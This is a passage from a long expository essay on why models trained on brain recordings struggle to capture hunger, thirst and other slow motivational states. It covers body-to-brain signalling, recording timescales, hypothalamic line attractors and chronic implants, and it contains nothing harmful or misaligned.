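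Gene expression offers a partial map of these signals. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* compared the neurons that make monoamines such as serotonin and dopamine with the neurons that have receptors for them. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* made a similar comparison for neuropeptides and found a dense network with a large, highly connected core. A modeller could use such maps to identify which neurons a chemical can affect, and so limit how a fitted model could mix chemicals. The maps do not show how much of each chemical is present at a given moment.

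Even when a recording's source is labelled, spikes do not show how much of each transmitter a neuron released, because some neurons release more than one. Randi and colleagues note that neurons in the dorsal raphe release both serotonin and glutamate, a fast transmitter, and that neurons in the ventral tegmental area release two or more of dopamine, GABA and glutamate.

### Alertness, chemicals and learning

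Arousal is the part of this hidden state that a model trained on recordings is most likely to recover, because it changes the activity of neurons in most of the brain and varies a good deal within an ordinary session. Researchers can check the model's estimate against pupil size. Arousal alone is not enough to model wants, since a thirsty mouse and a frightened mouse are both aroused. Allen and colleagues left open whether the widespread thirst signal they found was partly arousal.

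A model would need some labelled data to identify a particular chemical. Researchers could train a network on spikes and noradrenaline measurements from some mice, then have it estimate noradrenaline in others from spikes alone. Accurate estimates in undisturbed mice would not show that the network had identified noradrenaline, because it could estimate arousal and rescale it. A better test would compare the estimates with sensor measurements while researchers directly changed locus coeruleus activity, as in the ultrasound experiment, where arousal and noradrenaline did not change together.

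Estimating a chemical's level would still not reveal its effect on learning. In the example of the nine spikes, the connection grew only when the modulator was present, but the activity at that moment was the same with or without it. To learn this rule, a network would need data from the same neurons before and after the change, with the modulator high in some sessions and low in others while activity stayed similar. The recordings used to build the visual cortex twin lasted about an hour each and involved no rewarded task. The mice in the International Brain Laboratory map received water as a reward, but they had learned the task before the recordings began.

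## Missing signals from the body

A recording can include at least some of the neurons that release neuromodulators. But hunger and thirst also depend on signals from the stomach, kidneys, fat and blood, which brain electrodes do not record. If these signals vary during the recordings, a model trained on the recordings can learn how they affect neurons, but its training does not reward learning how eating and drinking change them.

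### Routes into the brain

*Neurophysiological dynamics of visceral signals in emotion, self and bodily consciousness* describes three routes from the body to the brain. Sensors in the organs send signals along the vagus nerve, which connects the brainstem to the chest and abdomen, and along nerves that enter the spinal cord. Hormones travel in the blood. Immune signals during an infection can make an animal avoid company and lose interest in pleasures. Some neurons, such as those involved in thirst, also sense the blood directly.

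| Signal | Source | Route | Main effect on drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osmolality | Blood | Sensed directly by the subfornical organ and OVLT | Raises thirst |
| Angiotensin II | Forms in the blood after the kidneys release an enzyme | Receptors in the same two structures | Raises thirst |
| Ghrelin | Mainly the stomach | Blood | Excites AgRP hunger neurons |
| Leptin | Fat | Blood | Quiets AgRP neurons over hours |
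| Insulin | Pancreas | Blood | Quiets AgRP neurons |
| Cortisol | Adrenal glands | Blood | Alters appetite and responses to stress |
| Sex steroids | Mainly ovaries and testes | Blood | Alter sexual motivation, over days or longer |
| Contents of the gut | Stretch and chemical sensors | Vagus and spinal nerves | Reduce hunger and thirst |
| Pressure in the heart and vessels | Stretch sensors | Mainly the vagus | Low pressure raises thirst |

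A hormone's level in the blood can differ from the level that reaches neurons. Cortisol and the sex steroids dissolve in fat and enter the brain easily. Peptide hormones such as ghrelin, leptin and insulin do not pass in freely (*Hypothalamic tanycytes internalize ghrelin from the cerebrospinal fluid*). Insulin needs a transport system with limited capacity, and the hypothalamus takes up more insulin than other regions do (*Insulin signalling in tanycytes gates hypothalamic insulin uptake*). After leptin is injected into the abdomen, the upper hypothalamus responds one to two hours later than the lower part (*Non-Neuronal Cells in the Hypothalamic Adaptation to Metabolic Signals*). A modeller who added blood tests to the training data would have to account for these delays.

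According to *The neurobiology of thirst and salt appetite* (Grove and Knight, 2024), about 70 per cent of the drinking that follows dehydration comes from the rise in blood osmolality and the rest from the loss of blood volume. In dogs, a day without water raised osmolality by 4 per cent and lowered volume by 13 per cent. Grove and Knight doubt some of the molecules proposed as osmolality sensors. They see no evidence that Nax detects osmolality, and mice without TRPV1 and TRPV4 had normal fluid balance in later studies. They consider another channel, TMEM63b, a promising candidate in the subfornical organ, but the mouse OVLT does not express it.

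### Two equations

The brain and the body each change partly in response to the other:

brain: x(t+1) = f(x(t), s(t), b(t))

body: b(t+1) = g(b(t), a(t), w(t))

Here x is brain activity and s is what the animal sees, hears and smells. The state of the body, b, includes osmolality, hormone levels and stomach contents. The brain's output, a, includes movements such as licking and hormones such as vasopressin. What the world supplies is w, for example whether the spout contains water.

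Training on recordings fits f, and a model that also predicts behaviour, such as OmniMouse, learns something about how a depends on x. The loss does not involve g, because the datasets contain no measurements of b to compare with a prediction. Usually b is also missing from the model's inputs, so the network has to absorb its effects in the ways described for hidden thirst neurons.

In an animal, the two equations form a closed loop, in which outputs change later inputs. When the mouse licks, water enters its body, and this change in the body alters its brain. A network with only the first equation can produce the licks, but they have no effect on b.

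### A simulated mouse that stays thirsty

Suppose a mouse is short of 1 millilitre of water and drinks 0.2 millilitres a minute until its thirst is gone. Let B be the shortage in its blood and W the water it has swallowed but not yet absorbed. A simple rule for thirst is

thirst = B − W

Suppose absorption begins after five minutes and ends after 45. For comparison, a researcher simulates thirst in a model trained on neural recordings by holding its activity at the thirsty end of the State direction that Allen and colleagues found, then lets the model run.

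| Minute | Shortage in blood, B (ml) | Unabsorbed water, W (ml) | Real mouse's thirst | Model's thirst | Water the model has "drunk" (ml) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 9.0 |

The real mouse stops after five minutes, while its blood is still as concentrated as before. Its thirst then stays at zero because each drop that leaves W also reduces B. The model keeps licking, and after 45 minutes it has drunk more than a third of a 25-gram mouse's body weight, but the model's thirst is unchanged.

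If the model had to infer thirst from its own activity, it would probably make the opposite error and drift towards satiety as it licked, even if the simulated spout were dry.

### Neurons that respond before the blood does

The rule includes the term W because of experiments on thirst neurons. Zimmerman, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking*, used fibre photometry to record calcium signals in thirst-promoting neurons of the subfornical organ. After a night without water, these neurons were highly active. When the mice began to drink, the activity started falling at the first lick and dropped sharply within a minute. The mice stopped drinking when the activity returned to its usual level. Blood osmolality, measured in other mice, had not changed five minutes after drinking began.

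Zimmerman and colleagues then tested what quiets the neurons. Showing mice water they could not reach had no effect, and neither did letting them lick an empty bottle several hundred times. Touching the inside of the mouth with cold metal did reduce activity, which may explain why sucking ice relieves thirst. Strong salt water quieted the neurons as quickly as fresh water did, but their activity began to recover after about a minute.

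In mice given food but no water, thirst neurons became more active as soon as the mice started eating, before their blood became more concentrated. Silencing these neurons greatly reduced how much the mice drank with their meals, but not how much they ate.

Hunger neurons respond even earlier. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, recorded AgRP neurons in the same way in mice that had fasted overnight. The signal fell by 37 per cent after a pellet of chow appeared in the cage, and 96 per cent of the change came before the first bite. A rubber stopper of similar size had little effect. Peanut butter lowered the signal by 54 per cent, and it also lowered the signal when a container kept the mice from eating it. Mice that had eaten freely responded to peanut butter but not to chow.

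The drop lasts only if the mouse then eats. Spike recordings in *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking* also showed both rapid responses to food cues and slower changes over the day, so the effect is not limited to calcium imaging.

A dataset that included hunger and thirst neurons would capture much of their fast activity, and the causes of that activity, such as the sight of food, are easy to film. However, these fast changes adjust a baseline that slower signals from the blood set. Without data on those slower signals, a model might learn that food lowers the activity of hunger neurons without learning what raises it again.

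### Separate signals for mouth and gut

The mouth signals how much fluid an animal has swallowed, but not how salty it is. Zimmerman, Huey and colleagues (2019), in *A gut-to-brain signal of fluid osmolarity controls thirst satiation*, infused fluids directly into mice's stomachs through a tube. Water quieted the thirst neurons after about 105 seconds, and concentrated salt water excited them. The size of the change was proportional to the fluid's concentration. Cutting the vagus nerve below the diaphragm greatly reduced the response.

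An infusion of water stopped thirsty mice from drinking, unless the researchers used light to keep the thirst neurons active. In the median preoptic nucleus, individual neurons combined signals from the mouth, the gut and the blood, so a modeller could not assign each signal to its own group of cells.

Different inhibitory neurons relay the two satiation signals. In *Neural Architecture Underlying Thirst Regulation*, Augustine (2019) found that one group in the median preoptic nucleus responds to the act of drinking, and another in the subfornical organ responds to dilute fluid in the gut. Disabling the first group made mice drink too much.

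*Temporally and Spatially Distinct Thirst Satiation Signals* (2019) then used a fast dopamine sensor to test whether a fall in thirst acts as a reward, which Leib and colleagues' experiments had left open. Drinking triggered dopamine release, but reducing thirst without drinking did not. Switching on thirst-quenching neurons in water-deprived mice also did not activate dopamine neurons. The reward term r in the prediction-error formula therefore seems to depend more on water in the mouth than on the relief of thirst.

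But Grove and Knight also describe a slower response in dopamine neurons as the body rehydrates, which helps animals learn the flavours of fluids that rehydrate them. A model with simulated licks but no body might reproduce the quick response, but it would have nothing to trigger the slow one.

Feeding has a similar division. In *Sequential appetite suppression by oral and visceral feedback to the brainstem*, one type of neuron in the nucleus of the solitary tract responded to the taste of food and limited bursts of eating that lasted seconds. Another type responded to stretching of the gut and reduced appetite for tens of minutes.

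The brainstem's response to food also depends on how the food reaches the stomach. In *Cellular coding of ingestion in the caudal brainstem*, Ly, Yi and colleagues found that most neurons in this area became steadily more active over many minutes when food went straight into the stomach. When mice ate the same food, most of the neurons responded for seconds at a time. A simulated body that signaled only the weight of food in the stomach would therefore give a brainstem model the wrong kind of input.

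### Drinking without absorbing

Surgeons can make an opening in an animal's gullet or stomach so that the water it swallows drains out. Such an animal is the nearest real equivalent of the simulated mouse. *The Neurocircuitry of fluid satiation* reports that these animals drink much more than they need, and many continue until they seem exhausted. But in 1930s experiments that Grove and Knight describe, thirsty dogs with such an opening stopped after drinking the amount they needed, then began again several minutes later.

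The simple rule fits the dogs' behavior. Swallowed water raises W and brings thirst to zero, but B never falls, so thirst returns as the effect of W fades.

Liu, Namkung and colleagues (2026), in *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation*, a preprint from October, may explain why other animals kept drinking. In their experiments, drinking without absorption quieted the thirst neurons for tens of minutes, in proportion to the amount drunk. The effect weakened when the animals repeated the experience, so the researchers conclude that it is a learned prediction about the body. In the rule, this means replacing W with kW:

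thirst = B − kW

An animal starts with k near 1, because water normally reaches the blood. If water repeatedly fails to arrive, k falls, and the same amount of drinking removes less thirst. The animal needs the second equation to learn this, because B shows when the prediction is wrong. A recording-trained model could learn an average k from its dataset, but once researchers froze its weights, it would keep that value however often the simulated water failed to arrive.

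### Does wanting require a body?

Some neuroscientists think the body does more than supply input to the brain. The neurologist Antonio Damasio has argued since the 1990s that feelings are the brain's perception of changes in the body, and that they evolved because they help an organism stay alive. In 2019 he and Kingson Man proposed building robots from soft, easily damaged materials. They suggested that a machine's need to keep itself intact might give it a source of motivation and something like feeling.

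Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, takes a similar position in his 2021 book *Being You*. He describes emotions and moods as the best guesses the brain makes about the state of the body in order to control that state. *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness* likewise attributes the "feeling mind" to the system of nerves, blood-sensing organs and brain centres that monitors and regulates the body.

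A thirsty animal seeks water, which restores a quantity that the animal must keep within limits. If a model has no such quantity, its licking satisfies no need. People want many things, such as music, that correct no bodily shortage, and Berridge's rats wanted salt because of an attractive cue as well as a need. These examples weaken the claim that every want corrects an imbalance, but they don't show that a brain could develop wants without ever having had a body to regulate.

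The claim about feeling is harder to test. Someone could write both equations into a program and let it regulate a simulated body. Seth doubts that this would be enough for consciousness, because he thinks consciousness may depend on the living material itself. Damasio's theory leaves more room for a substitute. He proposed an "as-if" loop in which the brain changes its own map of the body without the body changing first. Even then, the brain would have learned those maps from a real body.

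### Patients with weaker signals from the body

If feelings depend on the body, people who lose bodily sensation should have weaker emotions. In 1966 George Hohmann published interviews with 25 men who had spinal cord injuries. They reported weaker anger and fear than before their injuries, especially if the injury was high in the spinal cord and had cut off sensation from more of the body. But in 1988 Kathleen Chwalisz and her colleagues found that people with spinal cord injuries still had strong emotions, in some cases stronger than before the injury.

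Pure autonomic failure is a rare disease that damages the nerves controlling heart rate, blood pressure and sweating, so a patient's heart does not race normally in fear. In 2001 Hugo Critchley and colleagues found that these patients' emotions were slightly blunted. In 2004 Heims and colleagues found that such patients performed normally on tests of social and motivational ability, including a gambling task.

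This evidence counts against the idea that people need to feel a pounding heart to be afraid or to care about an outcome. We can infer much less from it about hunger, thirst or the need for a regulated body. A spinal injury leaves the vagus nerve intact because the vagus enters the brain directly, and autonomic failure mainly affects outgoing nerves. Both groups of patients still have hormones, blood chemistry and neurons that monitor them, and they had years of ordinary bodily experience before their injury or illness. Nobody could survive losing all these signals, so studies of patients cannot settle the question.

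### Simulating the inputs

Another reply is that a modeller could simulate the body, since it sends the brain few inputs compared with the eyes. *Human organ donor-derived vagus nerve biopsies allow for well-preserved ultrastructure* estimated that the human vagus nerve has about 112,000 fibres at the neck, with wide variation between samples. According to *Vagal stimulation in heart failure*, about 80 per cent of vagal fibres carry signals towards the brain, which would make roughly 90,000 on each side, compared with about a million fibres in an optic nerve. Many vagal fibres serve the same organ, so the number of independent quantities to simulate is probably far smaller.

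Parts of the body equation already exist. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted a computer model of glucose and insulin, built at the universities of Virginia and Padua, as a substitute for animal tests of some insulin-dosing programs. Homeostatic reinforcement learning uses simple equations for bodily needs to determine an artificial agent's rewards.

This reply is strong for g but weaker for f. A simulated body could give the network a ghrelin level every second, but the network would have no fitted connections through which ghrelin could act. To learn them, it would need recordings in which ghrelin varied independently of food, time and behaviour. Chen and colleagues injected ghrelin, which raised the AgRP signal by about 71 per cent within five minutes, and a pellet of chow then reversed much of the rise. But they recorded one cell type at a time, through a single fibre.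 Repeating the injections while recording from many regions would show how the signal spreads, and infusions into the stomach could do the same for signals from the gut.

### Simulated animals with bodies

Researchers have put simulated nervous systems into simulated bodies, so each system's output affects what it senses from the outside world. None of the main examples includes feedback through the blood or the gut.

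The OpenWorm project simulates the muscles and flexible body of the worm *C. elegans* in fluid. BAAIWorm, which a Beijing group published in 2024, connects detailed models of 136 neurons to a body with 96 muscle cells. Its virtual worm moves towards food by following a chemical gradient, but the food doesn't affect its internal state, so the worm would behave the same whether starved or fed.

Simulated bodies of the fruit fly are more detailed. NeuroMechFly, from a Swiss laboratory, has jointed legs that touch and grip the ground, and its second version adds vision and smell. Another model, from the Janelia Research Campus and Google DeepMind, can walk and fly.

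In 2024 Philip Shiu and his colleagues built a simple model of the whole fly brain from its wiring map. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted activity in a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts. Flies respond to weaker sugar when they are starved, but the model has no variable for starvation, so it would give the same response before and after a meal.

In 2024, researchers at Harvard and Google DeepMind trained a network to make a simulated rat's body imitate the recorded movements of real rats. The network's activity predicted neural activity in the real rats' motor cortex and striatum better than measurements of their movements did. This is good evidence that a body helps a model explain the control of movement. But training rewarded the network according to how closely the virtual rat copied the real one. The virtual rat has weight, joints and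 contact with the floor, but no fluid to lose or fat to burn, so it can copy a rat walking to a water bottle without needing water.

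## Short recording sessions and slow drives

A mouse takes hours to become hungry, and a simulated body that burned fat would have to take hours too. Most recordings last an hour or two, and most networks trained on them receive about a second of activity at a time. A slow drive hardly changes within a session, so a network has little chance to learn how the drive rises and falls.

### How many samples a session contains

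Measuring a mouse's hunger twice in the same minute gives almost no more information than measuring it once. A long recording can therefore contain millions of measurements but only a few independent samples of a slow state. Suppose that a state's resemblance to its own past fades exponentially, falling to about 37 per cent after a time τ. A recording of length T then contains about

N = T / 2τ

independent samples. Sessions in the International Brain Laboratory's map last roughly 1.4 hours. The table applies the formula to one of them, using round values of τ.

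| State | Assumed τ | Samples in 1.4 hours | Time needed for ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alertness | 10 seconds | 252 | 3 minutes |
| Aggressive arousal | 100 seconds | 25 | 33 minutes |
| Hunger | 3 hours | 0.2 | 2.5 days |
| Sleep pressure | 12 hours | 0.06 | 10 days |
| Mouse oestrous cycle | 1 day | 0.03 | 20 days |
| Menstrual cycle | 1 week | 0.004 | 20 weeks |
| Puberty, ageing | 1 year or more | 0.0001 or less | 20 years or more |

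The oestrous cycle is the four- to five-day hormonal rhythm that determines when a female mouse is fertile. It has four stages, so τ is set to one day, roughly the length of one stage. For a 1.4-hour session, the formula gives 1.4 / (2 × 24) = 0.03. This is far below 1, so the state barely moved and the session counts as a single sample. The formula is only a rough guide for a regular rhythm, but a direct calculation supports the same conclusion, because a smooth four-day rhythm covers less than 5 per cent of its range in 1.4 hours, even when it is changing fastest.

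For slow states, N depends much more on the time between the first and last measurements than on the hours of data. Twenty recordings of about four minutes each, one a day, also add up to 1.4 hours, but they would contain about ten samples of the oestrous cycle instead of one.

Experimenters can make some drives change faster. Allen and colleagues' mice went from thirsty to sated within one session by drinking, but an ordinary session still contained only one such change.

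### The input window

A short input window is less of a problem for detecting a state than for learning how it changes. Allen and colleagues could tell thirsty mice from sated ones using only neural activity from the second before each odour, so a network could do the same. But training on one-second windows teaches a network almost nothing about how long thirst lasts.

Over the 200 milliseconds that a network has to forecast in BrainWideBench, a state with a time constant (τ) of 100 seconds fades by 0.2 per cent, and one with a τ of 1,000 seconds fades by 0.02 per cent. Confusing the two would add an error far smaller than the noise in the spike counts. The error would be much larger if the network ran on its own forecasts for ten minutes, because the faster state would have fallen to 0.2 per cent of its starting level and the slower one to 55 per cent.

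### Why pooling sessions only partly helps

When a state such as hunger stays constant throughout a session, its effect is mixed up with everything else that differs between sessions. Pooling hundreds of sessions increases the number of samples, and some of the mice were probably hungrier than others, but pooling alone does not separate these effects.

If a neuron in a hungry mouse fires 8 spikes per second, its usual rate might be 8, with no effect of hunger, or 5, with hunger adding 3. Recording a different neuron that fires at 5 in a sated mouse would not show which is true. The modeller would have to record the first neuron again after the mouse had eaten.

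Averaging over many neurons may not avoid this problem, even though a region's typical rate should be similar in different mice. Probes placed a fraction of a millimetre apart sample different cells, and a state can raise some neurons' firing while lowering that of others, as thirst did in Allen and colleagues' mice.

A network's design can also hide the animal's internal state. OmniMouse learns a code for each session and each animal, and this code can capture anything that stays constant for an hour, including hunger. The code would improve the network's predictions for that session, but nobody could use it to make the simulated mouse hungrier without knowing which part represented hunger. Researchers could look for that part if they had noted when each mouse last ate. They could easily record this, along with the time of day and, for females, the stage of the estrous cycle.

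Even with these notes, pooling works properly only if the state varies independently of the animal and the equipment. If one laboratory tests its mice in the morning and another in the evening, a network can't separate sleep pressure from differences between the laboratories. Within a session, electrodes drift while hunger or thirst changes. The best design would test each animal in several states on different days, in random order, and follow the same neurons throughout.

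### A state of aggression that lasts minutes

The clearest recordings of slow drive-like states in single neurons come from the outer lower part of the ventromedial nucleus of the hypothalamus (VMHvl). Stimulating VMHvl neurons that have an oestrogen receptor makes male mice attack, but during natural fights few of these neurons are active specifically when the mouse attacks.

*An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* offers an explanation for this puzzle. The researchers reanalysed calcium imaging from head-mounted microscopes in six male mice. They reduced each mouse's neural activity to seven or eight dimensions and fitted equations for how activity moved among them. One dimension had a time constant of more than 100 seconds, far longer than the others. It accounted for about a fifth of the variance, and about a fifth of the neurons contributed to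 it.

Activity along this dimension rose as the encounter escalated. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.30 when the mouse sniffed the intruder, 0.66 when it mounted the intruder to assert dominance and 0.82 when it attacked. Attacks lasted about five seconds on average, but the activity stayed high between attacks and for tens of seconds after the researchers removed the intruder. Mice with longer time constants were more aggressive.

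The researchers interpret this slow dimension as an approximate line attractor, which can hold activity at many levels. They found no line attractor in the medial preoptic area, another part of the hypothalamus, where neural activity changed quickly and neurons tended to respond to particular actions.

The recordings are short for a state this slow. Encounters with other males lasted about five minutes on average, so each contained about 300 s / (2 × 100 s) = 1.5 independent samples. Encounters with females lasted about 11 minutes, or 3.4 samples. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the shape of a few rises and falls, and an outside signal that ramped up during the fight could produce the same shape. Qian and colleagues had shown that a model fitted to some of a circuit's neurons can contain a line attractor that the circuit lacks.

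### Pushing the activity with light

Three of those researchers and several others then ran the test this objection calls for in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (Vinograd, Nair and colleagues, 2024). They had to hold each mouse's head still under a large microscope, which kept it from fighting. Many of the neurons that are active when a mouse fights are also active when it watches other mice fight, so the researchers let the mice watch a fight, fitted the model and picked out the neurons that contributed most to the slow dimension. After removing the other mice, they used shaped beams of light to activate five of these neurons at a time.

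Each pulse of light lasted two seconds, with 20 seconds between pulses. Activity along the slow dimension rose with each pulse and did not fully fall back before the next, so the effects accumulated, levelling off after the third pulse. When the researchers activated five neurons from a faster dimension, activity jumped away from the line and then returned to about where it had been. If they had first moved activity further along the line, it returned to the new position. Activating randomly chosen neurons outside both dimensions had neither effect.

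This is much stronger evidence than a fitted model alone, because there was no fight that could have driven the slow activity. The effect also spread to slow-dimension neurons that the light had not targeted. The state lasted longer in mice whose slow-dimension neurons influenced one another more strongly (r² = 0.87 across eight mice). The strength of this influence was not related to how fast activity rose during the observed fight, so signals from outside the VMHvl may drive the rise while local connections slow the decline.

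The stimulation produced no obvious change in the mice's behaviour, so the link between the neural state and motivation remains unproven. The mice were also watching a fight rather than taking part in one. However, in separate imaging of mice that did both, about 70 per cent of the slow neurons were the same in both situations.

### A state that appears for a day

Researchers can use female mice to compare a state lasting minutes with a cycle lasting days. In *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor*, Liu, Nair and colleagues (2024) imaged a group of VMHvl neurons that control whether a female accepts a male. In 15 receptive females, the slowest dimension of the neurons' activity had a time constant of about 111 seconds, and the next slowest about 25 seconds. Activity along the slowest dimension climbed over successive bouts of mating and peaked just before the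 male ejaculated. It stayed high when the researchers used light to interrupt the male for one to five minutes.

The team followed the same neurons in four females through the oestrous cycle, comparing one receptive day with two unreceptive days in each animal. They measured the attractor by taking the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the longest time constant and the second longest:

score = log₂ (τ₁ / τ₂)

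The average score was 1.9 on receptive days, a ratio of about 3.7. On unreceptive days it was 0.05, a ratio of about 1.04, so no dimension stood out as slow. The males still mounted the females on those days, but activity rose only briefly before returning to baseline. Removing the ovaries eliminated the attractor, and hormone injections restored it.

A steady change over the days of imaging, such as fading of the fluorescent indicator, can't easily explain the difference, because neurons that contributed to the slow dimension were more persistent on receptive days whichever kind of day came first. The researchers also used oestrogen to vary receptivity in another six females, and activity along the slow dimension accounted for 62 per cent of the variation in how much time these females spent accepting the male.

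The neurons' average response to mounting was about the same on receptive and unreceptive days, so a method that recorded only the average would have missed the change. A network trained on a single unreceptive day could describe that day correctly and be badly wrong two days later. Here the hormones change the rules by which activity evolves, not just its level. A modeller who pooled the days without labels could get an average of the two sets of rules, which would not describe any mouse on any day.

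These three studies come from one laboratory and share several authors and a main method of analysis. *The neural computation of affective internal states in the hypothalamus*, a review from the same laboratory (Nair, Vinograd and colleagues, 2025), proposes that line attractors may encode the intensity and duration of many internal states. So far there is much better evidence for this in aggression and mating than in hunger or thirst.

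### Hunger and hormones together

Drives also combine, which multiplies the number of conditions a dataset needs. *Integration of hunger and hormonal state gates infant-directed aggression* (Cao, Ammari and colleagues, 2025) reports that virgin female mice normally ignore pups or care for them, but often attack them after a few hours without food. The proportion that attacked levelled off after about three hours and fell when the mice could eat again.

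Whether hungry mice attacked pups also depended on the stage of their oestrous cycle. Seventy per cent attacked in metoestrus, compared with 32 per cent in oestrus, the fertile stage. The ratio of progesterone to oestradiol, the main oestrogen, predicted attacks, but the level of either hormone alone did not. Hunger and hormonal state act on the same neurons in the medial preoptic area, through ion channels that affect how easily the neurons fire. When the researchers removed the oestrogen receptor there, all the hungry mice attacked, compared with the 40 per cent expected from their cycle stages. When they removed the progesterone receptor, 23 per cent attacked, compared with an expected 53 per cent.

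A dataset that covered this interaction would need fed and hungry mice at each of four stages, which makes eight conditions. Adding thirst would double that to sixteen. Sampling each state adequately on its own would not be enough, because the effect of hunger changes from day to day.

In this study, Cao and colleagues used light to activate the fibres that run from the AgRP hunger neurons to the medial preoptic area of well-fed mice. Stimulation for 15 minutes before the mice met a pup had no effect, but stimulation for 30 minutes made all five mice attack. The light pulses were the same throughout, so a network that received one second of the hunger neurons' activity could not determine from it how long they had been active, though it might infer this from changes in the neurons they act on.

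### Ann Kennedy on slow molecules

Cao and colleagues attribute the delayed effect to neuropeptide Y, which the hunger neurons release. Ann Kennedy, a theoretical neuroscientist at Scripps Research who worked on the male aggression study, thinks such slow chemistry is common. In the podcast interview *BI 221 Ann Kennedy* (Brain Inspired, 2025), she recalls that theorists used to explain long-lasting activity by loops of neurons exciting one another, because an input's effect on a single neuron fades within a fraction of a second. She accepts that loops can sustain activity but suspects that biology usually relies on other slow processes, such as signalling inside cells, hormones in the blood and changes in gene expression.

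She is sceptical of plans to build a foundation model of the brain by recording every spike in every condition. She says a spike is "telling you that someone is talking", but not what they are saying. She also describes the standard ten-minute aggression test as a narrow sample, because although the mouse may make many different movements, the test covers one animal in one motivational state facing one kind of stimulus.

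One of her examples is a drive that builds up much more slowly than hunger. In mice that have lived alone for a long time, many parts of the brain and body make more of a neuropeptide called tachykinin 2, and the mice become more anxious and aggressive. Blocking the increase makes them behave like mice that have lived in groups. A one-hour recording would miss the change from one state to the other.

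The aggression circuit provides direct evidence for her view. In *A line attractor encoding a persistent internal state requires neuropeptide signaling*, Mountoufaris, Nair and colleagues used gene editing to disrupt the receptors for the neuropeptides oxytocin and vasopressin in the VMHvl neurons of adult mice. The mice attacked less and the line attractor disappeared, but the neurons' overall activity and their responses to particular behaviours fell only slightly. A test of one-second predictions might therefore barely distinguish these mice from normal ones.

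Simulations by Vinograd and colleagues also support a slow chemical signal as the explanation. Networks whose connections acted for about 20 seconds reproduced the slow state. Networks with fast connections, which act for about a tenth of a second, did not reproduce it at the connection density the team had measured. The researchers don't rule out a contribution from fast connections. A slow chemical and a loop of neurons are also compatible explanations, since neurons in a loop can signal to each other through a slow chemical.

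A slow state may not appear in the activity of the neurons that trigger it. In *Cell type-specific contributions to a persistent aggressive internal state in female Drosophila*, activating a small group of neurons left female flies primed for aggression for several minutes, but imaging showed no lasting activity in those neurons. Neurons further along the pathway may have kept the state going. A model fitted only to the imaged cells could not have learned this state from their activity.

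### Scanning one person every day

Oestradiol varies about eightfold and progesterone about eightyfold over the menstrual cycle. Researchers usually study these hormones' effects by scanning each woman once or twice. Bottenhorn, Salo and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasy and generalizability of contraceptive- and hormone-related functional connectomes*, report that fewer than 8 per cent of published brain-imaging studies of the menstrual cycle measured anyone more than three times.

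In a project called 28andMe, a 23-year-old woman had a blood test and a ten-minute resting fMRI scan every day for 30 days. She repeated this a year later while taking a contraceptive pill. Bottenhorn and colleagues combined her data with weekly scans of three other women. They found that contraceptive use was associated with widespread differences in the correlations between brain regions, while her own levels of oestradiol and progesterone were associated with fewer differences. These patterns varied in how well they carried over to the other women.

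An earlier analysis of the same woman's natural cycle, *Dynamic community detection reveals transient reorganization of functional brain networks*, found that the correlations were largely stable over the month, except for a brief reorganisation around ovulation that weekly scans could easily have missed.

With a τ of one week, though, 30 days of scans contain only about two independent samples of the hormonal state. Anything else that drifted during the month, such as her sleep or how used she was to the scanner, could look like an effect of the cycle. *Progesterone mediates brain functional connectivity changes during the menstrual cycle* describes an older pilot study with 32 scans spread over four cycles, which gives about eight independent samples. The study linked progesterone to connectivity in parts of the frontal and sensorimotor cortex, but it too had only one participant.

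Others, including Heller, Güllmar and colleagues (2025) in *Hormonal milieu influences whole-brain structural dynamics across the menstrual cycle*, have since densely sampled brain structure in several people. Sparse designs remain common. *Progesterone-associated adjustments in brain structure during menstruation and the periovulatory phase*, for instance, left out the phase when progesterone peaks, and its exploratory whole-brain results did not survive correction for multiple comparisons.

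For a modeller, the 28andMe data are the closest human equivalent of the recordings from female mice, but the scans only show correlations among 268 regions in a woman lying still, and each region covers far more tissue than a nucleus such as the VMHvl. The scans also don't measure what she wanted on any given day.

### Implants that stay in place

Following single neurons for weeks requires an implant. To image the hypothalamus, Liu and colleagues lowered a glass lens 0.6 millimetres wide and 7.3 millimetres long through the overlying brain and cemented it to the skull. The lens allows repeated imaging of the same cells, but it shows only one small patch of tissue and damages the tissue it passes through. The team imaged 16 to 207 neurons per mouse.

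In 2021, Nick Steinmetz and colleagues introduced Neuropixels 2.0, a smaller version of the probes used for the brain-wide map, and recorded from the same neurons in mice for more than two months. Sixty days of recording would give about 30 independent samples of the oestrous cycle, about a thousand times as many as the formula gives for one 1.4-hour session. The main large datasets described earlier came from shorter experiments. Electrodes can reach several regions along one track, but a laboratory would still need to implant many animals to cover as many regions as the International Brain Laboratory did.

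In a 2024 study, Nicholas Card and colleagues recorded for more than eight months from 256 electrodes in the speech-related cortex of a man with motor neurone disease. This is long enough to cover changes in sleep, appetite and mood, but they placed the electrodes to decode speech so that he could talk through a computer.

Some epilepsy implants, which detect abnormal bursts of brain activity and respond with stimulation, have operated for years. In 2018 Maxime Baud and colleagues analysed data from 37 people with such implants. The rate of these bursts rose and fell over days or weeks, most often with a period of 20 to 30 days, in both men and women. In some patients the rhythm was stable for up to ten years. A short recording could not have revealed these slow rhythms. However, the implants store mainly counts and brief clips from a few contacts, so the data don't show what individual neurons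 do during these rhythms.

Some newer deep-brain stimulators work in a similar way, logging the strength of one frequency band every ten minutes for weeks. This is frequent enough to follow hunger or sleep pressure, though too slow for speech or movement. Patients who already needed such a device near the hypothalamus for medical reasons could note their meals, sleep and cravings while it records.

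Puberty and ageing are harder to cover. Mice go through puberty in a few weeks, so an implant could in principle record all of it, though the skull is still growing. In people, puberty takes years and happens only once, so researchers mostly have to compare younger people with older ones. A model trained on those comparisons would have the same difficulty separating the effects of the state from differences between people.

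## Predicting a motivated brain and being a motivated agent

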